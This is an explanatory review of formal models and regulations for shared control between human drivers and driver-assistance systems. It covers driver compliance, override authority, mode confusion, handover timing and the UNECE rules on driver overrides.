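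The guarantee also applies only to the 13-state machine. Hajnorouzi and colleagues propose running the assistant with the full ACT-R driver and using any safety failures to improve the machine. They did not run this refinement loop, and they have no proof that it would finish. No human driver took part. The case study therefore shows that the steps can be combined to produce a strategy, but not that the strategy would keep a real driver safe.

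### Drivers who follow advice some of the time

If the assistant can only make suggestions, their effect depends on how often the driver follows them. *Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture* (Eiras, Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska, 2019) assumes that the driver follows a suggestion with probability γ and otherwise decides as if there had been none. If a driver would change lanes with probability *p* and the assistant suggests staying in lane, the probability of a lane change becomes (1 − γ)*p*.

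For the driver at *g* = −1, who changes lanes with probability 0.2, a compliance of 0.5 lowers the crash risk from 0.02 to 0.01 per step. To lower it to one in a million, the driver would have to comply 99.995% of the time. Advice can therefore reduce the risk considerably, but it is much less suitable than a block for ruling out a crash.

Eiras and colleagues also start from an ACT-R driver, but turn it into a Markov model. The simulated driver is on a two-lane motorway behind a slower car. The probability of moving to the left lane is *e* to the power −α*thw*, where *thw* is the headway, so it rises as the headway shrinks. The model also adds random errors to the driver's estimate of the distance. The assistant can suggest changing lanes, continuing or slowing down, and can add limited corrections to the driver's steering and acceleration.

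In one scenario, the driver travels at 25 metres per second, 50 metres behind a car travelling at 15. The crash probability is 0.489 without the assistant and 0.242 with it. These figures are useful for comparing the two cases but not as predictions, since real drivers often approach slower cars like this and crash less often than that. Eiras and colleagues call for validation with real data. In a random sample of 100 scenarios, the assistant also lowered the median crash probability and raised the median probability of completing the 500-metre road within 21 seconds.

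The master's thesis behind this work, Eiras (2018), *To Err is Human*, shows how much safety depends on the driver's compliance. In two test scenarios, an assistant that could only make suggestions reduced the crash probability to zero if the driver always complied. With aggressive drivers who complied only partly, the lowest crash probability it could achieve was 0.285 in one scenario and 0.294 in the other. In the second scenario, letting the assistant also control acceleration reduced this minimum to about 0.21, and adding steering reduced it to about 0.14. With cautious drivers, the full system achieved about 0.02. The type of driver mattered at least as much as the additional controls.

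Including the assistant's choices also makes the model much larger. In ten random scenarios, the model of the driver alone had between 85 and 364 states, while the one of driver and assistant had between 12,213 and 448,145. Building the larger model took nearly five minutes on average, so a car could not rebuild it for every new situation on the road.

### A driver who switches between two modes

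A driver's probabilities may also change during a manoeuvre. In the lane-change model of Wu and colleagues, the driver switches between easy and difficult modes according to a Markov jump process, so the chance of a switch depends only on the present mode. They estimated the switching rates from lane changes recorded on a Californian motorway. The driver leaves the easy mode at a rate of 0.0454 per second and the difficult mode at 0.1117 per second, so the easy mode lasts about 22 seconds on average and the difficult mode about 9. In the difficult mode, the driver reacts more strongly to differences in speed from the car ahead.

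In the simulations, the assistant misidentifies the new mode after 5% of switches, and its estimate can also change spontaneously. Wu and colleagues derive conditions under which the assistant's corrections work on average despite these errors.

Their guarantee concerns string stability, meaning that a disturbance shrinks as it passes from one car to the next. The driver's car merges between two others, and the measure is the ratio of the rear car's speed fluctuations to the front car's. The disturbance grows if the ratio is above 1. In 100 simulations in which the front car braked and accelerated again, the ratio averaged 1.585 with the driver alone and 0.857 with the assistant. In an example run, the assistant also shortened the lane change from 7.51 to 4.59 seconds.

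In the first version, the assistant contributed about three quarters of the total control effort, so a second version penalizes the assistant's effort. With a moderate penalty, the lane change took 5.98 seconds. As the penalty rose from 0.5 to 5, the assistant's share of the effort fell from about 0.75 to below 0.43, but the guaranteed limit on disturbances weakened.

Tests with recorded traffic were less favourable. When Wu and colleagues used a real lane change from the same motorway, this second version shortened the lane change by about a second but reduced the ratio only from 2.276 to 2.016, so the disturbance still grew. In two comparisons with cars that had Level 2 automation, the shared controller again changed lanes in less time (5.90 seconds instead of 7.17, and 6.26 instead of 9.27) but damped disturbances less well.

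Even a ratio below 1 would not rule out a collision, because the theorem limits the average size of speed fluctuations, not the smallest gap between the cars. The theorem also relies on an approximation that is accurate only for small disturbances. An assistant could keep the ratio below 1 and still need a separate rule about when to block.

### A driver who anticipates the assistant

In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy first, and the other (the follower) responds to it. *Stackelberg Meta-Learning Based Shared Control for Assistive Driving* (Zhao and Zhu, 2024) makes the assistant the leader and the driver the follower. The assistant predicts how the driver would respond to each strategy and picks the one with the best expected result.

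Their driver is only approximately rational. Let *Q*(*u*) be the value of action *u* to the driver, including its later consequences. The driver chooses *u* with probability

P(*u*) = exp(λ*Q*(*u*)) / Σ exp(λ*Q*(*v*)),

where the sum runs over all available actions *v* and λ measures how reliably the driver picks the better ones. Zhao and Zhu set λ to 10. If a driver has two options and one is better by 1, the driver then picks the worse one about once in 22,000 decisions. If the difference is only 0.139, the driver picks the worse one with probability 0.2, like the driver at *g* = −1. A fixed probability of 0.2 would stay the same if the assistant changed its strategy. In the Stackelberg model the probability can change, because the assistant's strategy affects the value of each action.

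The test road has three lanes with obstacles and ten positions along its length, and the car can travel at three speeds. The driver and the assistant can each speed up, slow down, change lanes, stop or do nothing. The driver decides only in the first and fourth of every five planned steps, to reflect people's limited capacity for planning, and the assistant controls the car in the other three.

Zhao and Zhu simulated five types of driver, who differ in how strongly they dislike obstacles and turning. In a process called meta-learning, the assistant first learns an average of the drivers' preferences, then adapts it to a particular driver using a small amount of data. With the adapted model, the car reached its destination with all five types. In one example, a careful driver without assistance got stuck behind an obstacle. In another, the assistant failed when it used the unadapted average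 model. When one driver turned left by mistake instead of accelerating, the assistant compensated and the car arrived one step late.

The experiment consists of single simulated trips, without success rates, and the simulated drivers choose by the same formula that the assistant uses to predict them. It shows that the assistant can learn a driver's preferences if the driver follows the formula, but does not test whether real drivers do. The assistant also adopts the driver's estimated preferences as its own, which removes most reasons for conflict. The formula gives every available action a positive probability, so it cannot be used to prove that the driver will never choose a dangerous one.

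Zhao and Zhu also consider a driver who always accepts the assistant's recommendations. They call this a degenerate case because the assistant then controls the car alone. Eiras found a crash probability of zero under the same assumption of full compliance, so advice gives its best result when the driver no longer decides anything.

### Drivers who change because the assistant is there

Drivers may check their mirrors less once an assistant catches their mistakes, and even a small change can matter. In the lane model, suppose a driver spends equal time at *g* = −1 and *g* = 0. Without an assistant, the driver tries to change lanes with probability 0.2 at −1 and 0.05 at 0. The other car draws level from −1 with probability 0.1, and stays alongside at 0 with probability 0.8. The crash risk is therefore 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 at −1 and 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 at 0, or 0.03 on average.

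An assistant that blocks only at *g* = 0 reduces the average risk to 0.01 if the driver's habits stay the same. But if the driver comes to rely on it, and the probability of trying to change lanes at −1 rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the average risk returns to 0.03, the same as without the assistant. These numbers are invented, but the calculation shows what a designer would need to measure.

A model can represent such a change by including the driver's reliance on the assistant in the state. With two levels of reliance, the lane model has 19 states instead of ten. The transition probabilities are hard to find. For example, data from drivers without an assistant cannot show how often a block makes a driver more careful and how often it makes the driver more dependent.

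The published models leave out most of this. The machine that Hajnorouzi and colleagues learned has 52 transitions, one for each combination of its 13 states and four headway levels, so it has no separate input for a hint or an override. It can represent a driver who reassesses the headway after a hint, but not one who learns to ignore hints or to depend on them. Eiras and colleagues keep γ constant, so a driver who has received ten false warnings is as compliant as one who has received none. The driver in Zhao and Zhu's model takes the assistant's strategy into account, but has fixed preferences once the assistant has adapted to them.

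Wu and colleagues' theorem assumes fixed rates of switching between the easy and difficult modes. In their simulation, however, the difficulty depends on the car's speed and the gap ahead, both of which the assistant influences. The difficult phase was shorter with the assistant, which is welcome but means that the assistant changes the driver behaviour that the theorem treats as given.

Shaikh and Krishnan (2013), in *A Framework for Analysing Driver Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, found a harmful effect of this kind in a model of a convoy. In the model, adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the car ahead, also allows for the driver's fatigue. As the driver tires, the system slows down to increase the distance. The journey then takes longer, which tires the driver more, so the system slows down further. After a few rounds, fatigue exceeds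 the acceptable level.

They found this loop by model checking the requirement that cruise control must not increase fatigue. The requirement held when they fixed the route, which limited the journey's length, and kept the cruise control on. When the driver could switch to manual control, they found cases where the car came too close to the one ahead.

Shaikh and Krishnan had no data on how all the influences on a driver combine, so they let the program try several simple formulas. A violation found this way proves that the problem occurs in the model under at least one of these formulas, but not that it occurs on real roads. The positive results are also limited, because the program typically explored only 100 rounds of the control loop.

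Worst-case rules avoid the problem of changing habits while the assistant is working, but they don't protect a driver who has come to rely on it and then switches it off or borrows a car without one. With a probability of 0.6 at *g* = −1, the crash risk without the assistant would be 0.06 per step, three times what it was before the driver had one.

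## Who has the last word when driver and assistant disagree?

Any driver will sometimes want to change lanes when the assistant blocks the change. A model has to specify whose choice then takes effect, which requires a definition of authority that does not depend on who is right or who usually gives way.

### What each party can force

Game logic provides such a definition by stating precisely what it means to force an outcome. *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (Pauly, 2002) calls a group of players effective for a set of states if the group can guarantee that the outcome lies in that set. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) applies the same idea to single moves and to strategies for longer runs, and writes ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩□φ if group *A* can keep φ true forever, whatever the others do. If *A* is the assistant and φ is "no crash", this formula is true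 in exactly the states of the safe set.

In lane 1 of the lane model, the car changes lanes only if the driver chooses "change" and the assistant chooses "allow". Either can keep the car in lane, the driver by choosing "keep" and the assistant by blocking, so the party that favours staying prevails in a disagreement. Alur and colleagues describe a railway crossing with a similar division of power. A train requests permission to enter, and a controller grants, denies or delays the request. The controller can keep the train out but cannot make it enter, because the train may give up a permission it has received.

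The driver can thus reach lane 2 if the assistant cooperates, but not if it opposes the move. Alur and colleagues call the ability to reach a goal with the assistant's cooperation collaborative possibility, and the ability to reach it despite the assistant's opposition adversarial possibility. "The driver can always change lanes" could mean either, so a manufacturer might truthfully claim it in the collaborative sense while buyers understand it in the adversarial sense.

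This analysis assumes the assistant can block anywhere, but the assistant in a real car runs a fixed program. If that program is the safe rule, the assistant always allows a lane change at *g* = −2 and 2, so the driver can force one there. The driver then has the last word in two of the five lane-1 states, and the assistant can stop a lane change in the other three.

Whether a party can force an outcome also depends on what it observes before it chooses. Suppose driver and assistant each steer left or right around an obstacle, and the car hits the obstacle if they steer in opposite directions. An assistant that senses the driver's movement first can force agreement by copying it. If both choose at the same moment, neither can do so. Alur and colleagues make the same point with two variables, *x* and *y*. An environment that sets *y* after seeing the new value of *x* can keep the two equal,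 but one that sets *y* independently cannot.

*A minimal coalition logic* (2024) names three assumptions usually built into such models: seriality, independence of agents and determinism. Independence means that any action open to the driver can occur together with any action open to the assistant. A motor that lets the assistant lock the steering wheel violates independence, because the driver cannot turn a locked wheel. The lane model satisfies independence by counting an attempt to change lanes as an action even if the attempt fails.

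### Giving the driver an "insist" action

Suppose the driver gets a third action, "insist", which changes the lane whether the assistant allows or blocks. In state (1, −1), the two parties can then force the following.

| Party | Stay in lane 1 | Move to lane 2 | No crash in the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver without "insist" | yes | no | yes |
| Assistant, if the driver cannot insist | yes | no | yes |
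| Driver with "insist" | yes | yes | yes |
| Assistant, if the driver can insist | no | no | no |

In the last column, the assistant loses the ability to rule out a crash because the driver gains the ability to force the car into lane 2. If the driver has an action that puts the car in lane 2 whatever the assistant does, and the other car has a permitted move that brings it alongside, the two moves together lead to state (2, 0), which is a crash. So in any state where the other car can come alongside, the driver and the assistant cannot both have these abilities.

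Little in the argument is specific to cars. Two separate parties can never force incompatible outcomes in the same state, because both outcomes would have to occur at once. In Pauly's logic, this follows from the superadditivity axiom, which combines the powers of two groups with no members in common.

States where a lane change is harmless also become unsafe. Repeating the backward calculation with "insist" adds (1, −1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) to the unsafe states in the first round and the other six in the second. For example, from (1, 2) the other car may drop back to 1 while the driver waits, and from lane 2 the driver may insist on returning to lane 1 with the other car close by. The assistant therefore can't guarantee from any state that there will never be a crash.

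The driver can guarantee safety from all nine non-crash states by always keeping the lane. Giving the driver the last word makes safety depend on the driver's choices. Whether crashes become more frequent depends on how often drivers overrule the assistant and in which states.

### Making the override harder, slower or conditional

A designer can require extra force on the wheel before the driver's "insist" takes effect. This makes the driver less likely to override the assistant by accident, and it does not change the table as long as the driver is strong enough. The guarantee is then that no collision occurs unless the driver pushes harder than the threshold. The threshold has to be low enough for the weakest driver to exceed and high enough that a startled driver does not, and there may be no value that meets both requirements.

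Another option is to let "insist" take effect only after the driver has kept it up for some time. Suppose a car alongside moves clear for good with probability 1/2 in each step, and the driver insists without looking. With no delay, the driver crashes with probability 1/2. A delay of three steps reduces this to 1/16, and a delay of nine steps to about 1/1,000. The probability never reaches zero, because the other car may stay alongside for any number of steps.

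A delay can be more useful if the assistant uses it to make room. Suppose the assistant can brake, which raises *g* by 1 per step, and the other car may gain ground but never drops back. Starting from *g* = −1, two steps of braking and blocking bring *g* to at least 1, where a lane change is safe under this assumption. With a two-step delay, the driver can therefore force the car into lane 2 and the assistant can still prevent every collision. This doesn't contradict the proof above, because the assistant leaves the dangerous states before the driver's "insist" takes effect.

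The drawback of the delay is that the driver cannot steer away quickly from something ahead. If a stopped vehicle is *h* steps away and the delay is *n* steps, a driver who relies on "insist" alone gets past only if *h* is greater than *n*. So a delay is most harmful when the driver has noticed an emergency that the assistant has not.

The designer might also let the driver override the assistant only in some states. Choosing those states by the assistant's own reading of *g* would be pointless, because the assistant doesn't block the driver when the reading shows a clear lane, and the driver would have no override when the reading wrongly shows a vehicle, which is when they would need it. The condition has to depend on something else, such as a second sensor or the driver's attention, as in Euro NCAP's rule for attentive drivers, described earlier.

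### Authority without knowledge

A driver who can override the assistant still has to know when to do so. Formally, under the definition of knowledge from Moses and Shamo mentioned earlier, *K*φ is true for a driver at a moment if φ is true at every moment of every possible run at which the driver has the same local state. For example, if the warning light for low brake fluid may be broken, a driver who sees that it is off does not know that there is enough fluid, even when there is.

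A driver in lane 1 who cannot see into the blind spot may try to change lanes and feel a block. The sensor may be working and the other car at −1, 0 or 1, or the sensor may be faulty and the other car far away. The driver's local state is the same in both cases, so the driver does not know whether lane 2 is occupied.

The "insist" action lets this driver force a move to lane 2, but the driver cannot insist only when the sensor is wrong. Suppose nine blocks in ten are false, and insisting against a correct block leads to a crash with probability 0.2. If a crash counts as a loss of 10,000, the average loss from insisting is 0.1 × 0.2 × 10,000 = 200. The loss from waiting is 3 if the false signal lasts three seconds. Even with such a poor sensor, the driver should wait, and the power to override the assistant has no value. It would have some value if waiting meant missing an exit and losing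 ten minutes, which is a loss of 600.

A person cannot follow a strategy that requires different actions in states they cannot tell apart, so logics of what players can force must exclude such strategies. Alur and colleagues show that when players have only partial information about the state, checking what they can force is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can do it in every case. They also identify a special case that a program can decide in exponential time.

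An indicator divides the driver's local state into several. If it shows only "assistant active", the driver cannot tell a correct block from a false one. If it shows either "vehicle detected" or "sensor fault", the driver can wait in the first case and look over their shoulder before insisting in the second. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, asks for this distinction in automatic parking. If the car is about to roll onto the ground around a tree, the driver should know whether the sensors cannot register the problem or the software misinterprets their data.

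The indicator can only show what the assistant has detected. If the assistant mistakes a reflection for a car, the indicator shows "vehicle detected" and the driver is no better informed. To catch such errors, the driver needs an independent source, usually a mirror. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) recommends that signals be identifiable, so that they stand out from the background, and distinguishable, so that people do not mistake one for another. A wheel that shakes in the same way for an occupied lane and a dirty sensor is identifiable but not distinguishable.

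### Knowledge for people with limited time

The definition of *K* credits people with too much, because anyone who knows some facts would also know everything that follows from them. Moses and Shamo cite the remark that a chess player with such powers would know the outcome of the game after the first move. They therefore add a bounded form of knowledge, built in three stages:

- Explicit knowledge is what the interface presents, such as a lit warning light.
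- Automatic knowledge adds what a person takes in without effort, such as which of two displayed speeds is higher.
- A single round of deductions then applies the person's rules about the system. Conclusions from this round cannot serve as premises for another.

Moses and Shamo limit people to one round of deduction because operators have little time. A driver blocked by the assistant might have the rule "if the wheel pushes back and the light is on, there is a vehicle alongside". An interface exceeds the limit if the driver must first deduce that a vehicle is alongside, then deduce from its speed that it will soon pass. Moses and Shamo give no measurements to support the limit and leave more precise limits to later research.

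Bounded knowledge can be false. Moses and Shamo call a system sound if everything in the first two stages is true and every rule used in the third is valid. To be adequate, a system must be sound and the person must recognise every unacceptable state. Their example of an inadequate system is an aircraft with a single indicator for "wheels up". When the indicator goes out, the pilot cannot tell whether the wheels are still moving or locked for landing.

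An imprecise sensor can make adequacy unattainable. On the longer road used earlier, where the reading may be off by one, a driver who relies on the light alone cannot have both a light that never misses a danger and a sound rule "light on means danger". To never miss a danger, the light must come on at readings from −2 to 2, the same readings at which the assistant has to block. But it may then also come on when the other car is at 3, so the rule is unsound. If the light comes on only at a reading of 0, the rule is sound, but the light misses some dangers.

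Moses and Shamo prove that in a sound system, anything a person knows in the bounded sense is true in every state the person cannot tell apart from the current one. So if an unacceptable state looks the same to the person as an acceptable one, no sound set of rules lets them recognise that it is unacceptable, however good the training.

They apply this result to the Therac-25, the radiation machine described earlier. In one run of their model, the operator enters the data, the machine processes them, she edits them, and the machine processes the edit before she starts the treatment. In another, she edits the data while the machine is still processing the original version. The machine then shows that it is ready, and she starts the treatment with the old values. The two runs look the same to her during treatment, so no adequate system is possible with that interface. Although she could withhold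 treatment, she lacked the information to know when she should.

Moses and Shamo propose disabling further action after an edit and turning the ready indicator red until the machine has processed the new data. The two runs then differ in what the operator sees before she can start the treatment, and they prove that her knowledge becomes satisfactory. The impossibility result depends on the model limiting her local state to the current status of the data entry and of the machine. An operator who remembered typing unusually fast and knew about the fault might have suspected that something was wrong, but a safe design should not require that memory or knowledge.

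### Checking for mode confusion

Mode confusion occurs when a person is wrong about which mode a machine is in. In *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002), Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann described a formal check for it. They represent the machine and the user's model of it as state machines, run them in parallel on the same inputs and look for mismatches. The display may indicate the wrong mode. The user may be able to trigger a mode change that is missing from their model, like a driver who does not know that a hard push overrides the block. Or the user may expect a change that the machine will not make, like a driver who wrongly believes that a hard push overrides the block.

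John Rushby automated a similar search in *Using Model Checking to Help Discover Mode Confusions and Other Automation Surprises*, also from 2002. He modelled the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner and a plausible version of a pilot's mental model of it. A model checker found a sequence in which the pilots expect the aircraft to level off at the selected altitude, but it keeps climbing because they have changed another setting. The search covers every sequence of inputs in the model, including those no test pilot would think of trying. It can find only confusions that follow from the mental model it is given, so a pilot with a different misunderstanding might still be surprised.

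The rules for current driving assistants could be checked in the same way. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, covers systems that assist with steering and speed together. The assistant resumes by itself after the driver overrides the speed control with the accelerator, but if the driver overrides it by braking, it must not resume until the driver takes a separate action.

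A driver who has used only the accelerator may conclude that the assistant always resumes. Each situation can be written as a pair, with the actual mode first and the driver's belief second. A search for mismatches starts at (active, active). Pressing and releasing the accelerator leads back to the same pair, but braking leads to (waiting, active). The driver now expects the car to keep its distance from a lorry ahead, but it will not. Searching four pairs is enough to find this mismatch.

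UNECE Regulation 171 requires the assistant's interface to be designed to avoid mode confusion with the car's other systems, and to display whether the assistant is active or on stand-by. A driver who looks at the display can correct a mistaken belief about which mode the assistant is in. The assistant must also give a visual signal and a sound or vibration when it suppresses a lane change, so a driver who requested one does not have to infer the refusal from the car staying in its lane.

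### What the law requires

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires that every driver be able to control their vehicle at all times. Belgium, Germany, France, Italy and Austria proposed an amendment, Article 8(5bis), on vehicle systems that influence driving (reproduced in the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad, 2016). Such a system is compatible with the driver's duty of control if it complies with international technical regulations, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. The treaty itself therefore does not require that the driver be able to override every assistant.

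According to the UK government's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and New Article 34 bis* (2021), a later addition, Article 34 bis, treats the requirement that every moving vehicle have a driver as satisfied while the vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with the applicable technical and national rules. The UN Treaty Collection records that the article was accepted in January 2022. Article 34 bis does not apply to assistants that only influence how a person drives.

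Where technical regulations apply, they mostly give the driver the last word. The 2018 amendment to UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 79* allows an emergency steering function to return the car to its original lane if the driver starts to change into a lane where there is another vehicle. The function must give a visual signal and a sound or vibration by the time it intervenes, and the driver must be able to override it with a force of at most 50 newtons.

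A force of 50 newtons, roughly the weight of 5 kilograms, at the rim of a steering wheel 38 centimetres across produces a torque of 9.5 newton metres. That is about three times what Euro NCAP allows for full points on driver acceptance. In the lane model's terms, the driver needs at most 50 newtons to "insist", so the emergency steering cannot guarantee that the cars never touch.

UNECE Regulation 79 also limits lane changes that the assistant carries out when the driver signals. The assistant must abandon the manoeuvre if a car approaching from behind would have to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared to keep a one-second gap. For a car travelling at 100 km/h with another approaching at 130 km/h, the minimum distance is about 43 metres. If the other car is closer than that, the assistant will not change lanes, but the driver can still do so by hand.

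Regulation 171 requires that the driver be able to override or deactivate the assistance at any time, again with a force of at most 50 newtons at the wheel. The assistant may stay active during the override if it gives priority to the driver's input. The driver's braking prevails if it slows the car more than the assistant does, and the driver's use of the accelerator prevails if it produces more acceleration. These rules apply to the assistance system itself, which must not switch off a separate emergency braking system while it is active.

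The EU applies the same principle to speed. Intelligent speed assistance detects the speed limit and either warns the driver or slows the car. According to the European Transport Safety Council's *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*, the driver must be able to override every type of system and switch it off for the rest of the journey. If the system cuts engine power at the limit, the driver overrides it by pressing the accelerator further. In its explanatory memorandum, the European Commission describes the driver as always in full control of the speed.

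The European Commission's (2023) rules also require manufacturers to report the share of driving time or distance in which drivers observe the detected limits and the share in which they override them. These ratios will show how often drivers override the assistant, but not whether they are right to do so. The rules refer to the "perceived" limit, meaning the one the system has determined. A driver who overrides the assistant may be speeding, or may have noticed that it has misread a sign.

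### Should the driver prevail?

The best argument for giving the driver the last word is that designers cannot foresee everything. An older version of Regulation 79 on EUR-Lex gives the example of a driver who overrides the steering assistance to avoid an unforeseen object in the road. Herrmann likewise argues that people make better decisions than automated systems when information is insufficient or ambiguous, and that reviewing an automated decision is of little use without the power to change it. He adds that interventions should be exceptional. If users repeatedly have to correct a system, its designer should change it.

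Automation that persists in an error can be deadly. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, software acting on a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. The pilots had switches that could cut off the software's control of the tail, but before the first crash their manuals did not describe the software, so the first crew had some authority over it but lacked the knowledge they needed to use that authority.

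People can also be wrong when they overrule a machine. In 2002, over Überlingen, Germany, a passenger aircraft's collision avoidance system instructed the crew to climb while an air traffic controller told them to descend. The crew descended and collided with a cargo aircraft that was also descending, as its own system had instructed. The collision killed all 71 people on the two aircraft.

Jalaeian and colleagues include "defer to people" among their fourteen design heuristics. They derived the heuristics from 120 articles and revised them after feedback from 21 practitioners. This process is good evidence that designers can apply them, but it did not test whether deferring to people prevents accidents.

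Overall accuracy is a poor guide to who should have the last word, because the last word matters only when the driver and assistant disagree. Suppose a driver wants to move into lane 2 on 10,000 occasions, and the lane is occupied on 1,000 of them. The driver judges correctly 95% of the time and the assistant 99%, with independent errors. The assistant will rightly block the driver about 50 times when the driver mistakes an occupied lane for a clear one, and wrongly block the driver about 86 times when the lane is clear and the driver knows it. The driver, though less accurate overall, is therefore right in 63% of these disagreements, mainly because the lane is usually clear.

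The assistant should still prevail here if a mistaken lane change leads to a collision 20% of the time. Letting the driver win every disagreement would cause about ten collisions, a loss of 100,000, and save three seconds on each of 86 occasions, a gain of 258. The driver should prevail only if more than about 12% of false blocks kept the driver from avoiding a collision. The proportion is probably much lower than that for ordinary lane changes on a motorway, but it could be far higher for sudden swerves, when a driver may be reacting to something the assistant has not detected.

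## When should control pass from one to the other?

An assistant that blocks a lane change leaves everything else to the driver. Other systems pass the whole driving task between the driver and the assistant, which Sheridan and Verplank called trading control. A model of trading has to specify who is driving at each moment, the penalty for a handover and how long the handover takes.

### Control as part of the state

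To represent changes of control, the lane model needs one more variable, *c*, which is D if the driver is in control and A if the assistant is. Only the choice made by the party in control moves the car, so the assistant can now change lanes itself. The joint state becomes (ℓ, *g*, *c*), and the number of states rises from 10 to 19 rather than 20, because the crash state needs no second copy. A handover is an action that changes *c*. If it takes two steps, the state must also record that a handover is under way and in which direction, so *c* needs four values and the model has 37 states.

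Suppose the driver is in control, the expected cost per step is 5 with the driver and 3 with the assistant, and each switch adds a cost of 8. With *n* steps remaining, the total is 5*n* if the driver continues and 8 + 3*n* if the assistant takes over. Switching therefore lowers the total only if more than four steps remain. If the handover takes two steps and the driver stays in control during it, the threshold rises to six. If the handover is immediate but the driver has to take over again at the end, which adds another 8, the threshold is eight.

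The best choice also depends on who is already in control. With three steps left, whichever of the driver and the assistant is in control should keep it, because the gain from switching would not make up for the switching penalty. If the advantage alternates between the two every three steps, a rule that always picks the better party gains 6 from each switch but incurs a penalty of 8, so never switching would be better.

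### Learning who should drive

*Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team* models these decisions as a two-layer Markov decision process. In the upper layer, a switching policy picks which party acts next, based on the current state and who was last in control. In the lower layer, that party chooses an action according to its own policy, and the environment determines the next state. Each step has three costs: one for the action in that state, one for giving control to that party, and one for switching if control has changed. A designer can raise the cost of human control to reduce the driver's work, or the cost of switching to avoid frequent handovers.

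If all the probabilities are known, one can find the best switching policy by working backwards from the last step. Let *v*ₜ(*s*, *c*) be the lowest expected cost from step *t* onwards if *c* was last in control. Then

*v*ₜ(*s*, *c*) = min over *c′* of [control cost of *c′* + cost of switching from *c* to *c′* + Σ π_*c′*(*a* | *s*) (cost of *a* in *s* + expected *v*ₜ₊₁(*s′*, *c′*))],

where the sum runs over all actions *a*. In (1, −1), the driver from the earlier examples has a crash risk of 0.02 per step, which is an expected loss of 200. An assistant that keeps the lane there avoids this loss, so it should take over even for a single step.

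An earlier version of the paper, *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* (2020), begins with the case in which the human's policy is known. The published version also covers unknown policies and an unknown environment, which the algorithm learns over many episodes. The algorithm estimates each party's habits separately from the effects of actions, whereas a standard learning algorithm would estimate only where the car ends up when a given driver is in control. Separate estimates help when many drivers use similar roads, because their cars can share estimates of traffic and each car has to estimate only its own driver's habits from scratch.

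The paper measures the algorithm's performance by regret, the total extra penalty it incurs compared with the best switching policy. It proves that, with high probability, regret grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. For example, if regret is 1,000 after 10,000 steps, it will be about 10,000 after a million, so the average per step falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The bound limits total regret but not the penalty from any single event, and with the penalties used here, one collision would account for the whole 10,000.

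The algorithm's optimistic way of learning is also a problem for a car. It computes the switching policy as if the parties and the environment behaved in the most favourable way consistent with the data. If it has little data on how a driver handles occupied lanes, it may give that driver control there to collect more. This is dangerous on a motorway, although it is an efficient way to learn in a simulation.

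In simulations, the algorithm outperformed UCRL2, a well-known general-purpose learning algorithm, on the standard test problem RiverSwim and on an obstacle avoidance task with teams of one human and one machine driver. The model assumes that each driver's choice depends only on the present state. It leaves out differences in reaction time, as well as switches of control that the human starts, although UNECE rules require that human drivers be able to override assistance at any time.

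### When an override is worth attempting

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, August 2026) presents Flip-Team, a model that includes switches of control. The system's dynamics include a variable for who is in control, and both parties can request a switch at each step.

| In control now | Neither asks | Only the assistant asks | Only the human asks | Both ask |
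|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | Human | Human | Assistant |
| Assistant | Assistant | Assistant | Human with probability *p*, otherwise assistant | Human |

Making a request costs the human *h* and the assistant *a*, and both act to minimise the same total cost. Suppose the assistant is in control, and the team would save Δ in future costs if the human were in control instead. Compared with doing nothing, an override attempt by the human that succeeds with probability *p* changes the expected cost by *h* − *p*Δ, and a joint handover changes it by *h* + *a* − Δ.

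The attempt is better than doing nothing if Δ is at least *h*/*p*, and at least as good as a joint handover if Δ is at most *a*/(1 − *p*). Both conditions can hold only if

*p* ≥ *h*/(*h* + *a*).

This critical threshold is 0.6 when *h* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.2. If *p* is below this threshold, the human should never attempt an override alone, because either a joint handover or doing nothing is better.

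*Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026), a companion paper, derives the switching rule for general systems. The proof omits a comparison between a joint handover and doing nothing, and the printed rule is wrong when *p* is low. For *p* = 0.3 and Δ = 0.4, it calls for a joint handover, which loses 0.5 to gain 0.4. Below the critical threshold, the parties should hand over only if Δ exceeds *h* + *a*.

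The two papers also interpret *p* differently. In *Flip-Team* it is the probability that an attempted override succeeds, which in a car would depend mainly on the steering and the software. In the other paper it is the human's "override propensity", or how likely they are to use their authority to override. The formula fits the first meaning better, because it includes the human's cost *h* even if control does not switch. If *h* applies only when the human intervenes, the expected change in cost is *p*(*h* − Δ). Relying on the human is then better than doing nothing whenever Δ exceeds *h*, however small *p* is, so the critical threshold disappears.

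For use in practice, Banik and Hovakimyan propose estimating *p* from observed behaviour. One method divides the number of overrides at a given point in the task by the number of times the human could have overridden there. The other updates the estimate during the task:

new estimate = λ × old estimate + (1 − λ) × (1 if the human overrides, 0 if not).

With λ = 0.9, two steps without an override lower an estimate of 0.7 to about 0.57, below the threshold of 0.6. The proposed response is to stop relying on the human and consider an alert. But a driver who watches the road and sees nothing wrong does not intervene either, so the estimate can fall while the driver is fully attentive.

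### From a quadrotor to a car

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the model on a simulated four-rotor drone that had to descend to a target altitude within 30 steps of 0.1 seconds. The simulated human corrected errors quickly but at a high cost, while the autonomous controller corrected them more slowly at a lower cost. The probability *p* was fixed in advance at 0.3 for the first nine steps, 0.7 for the next 13 and 0.4 for the last eight, so the test does not evaluate the method for estimating it.

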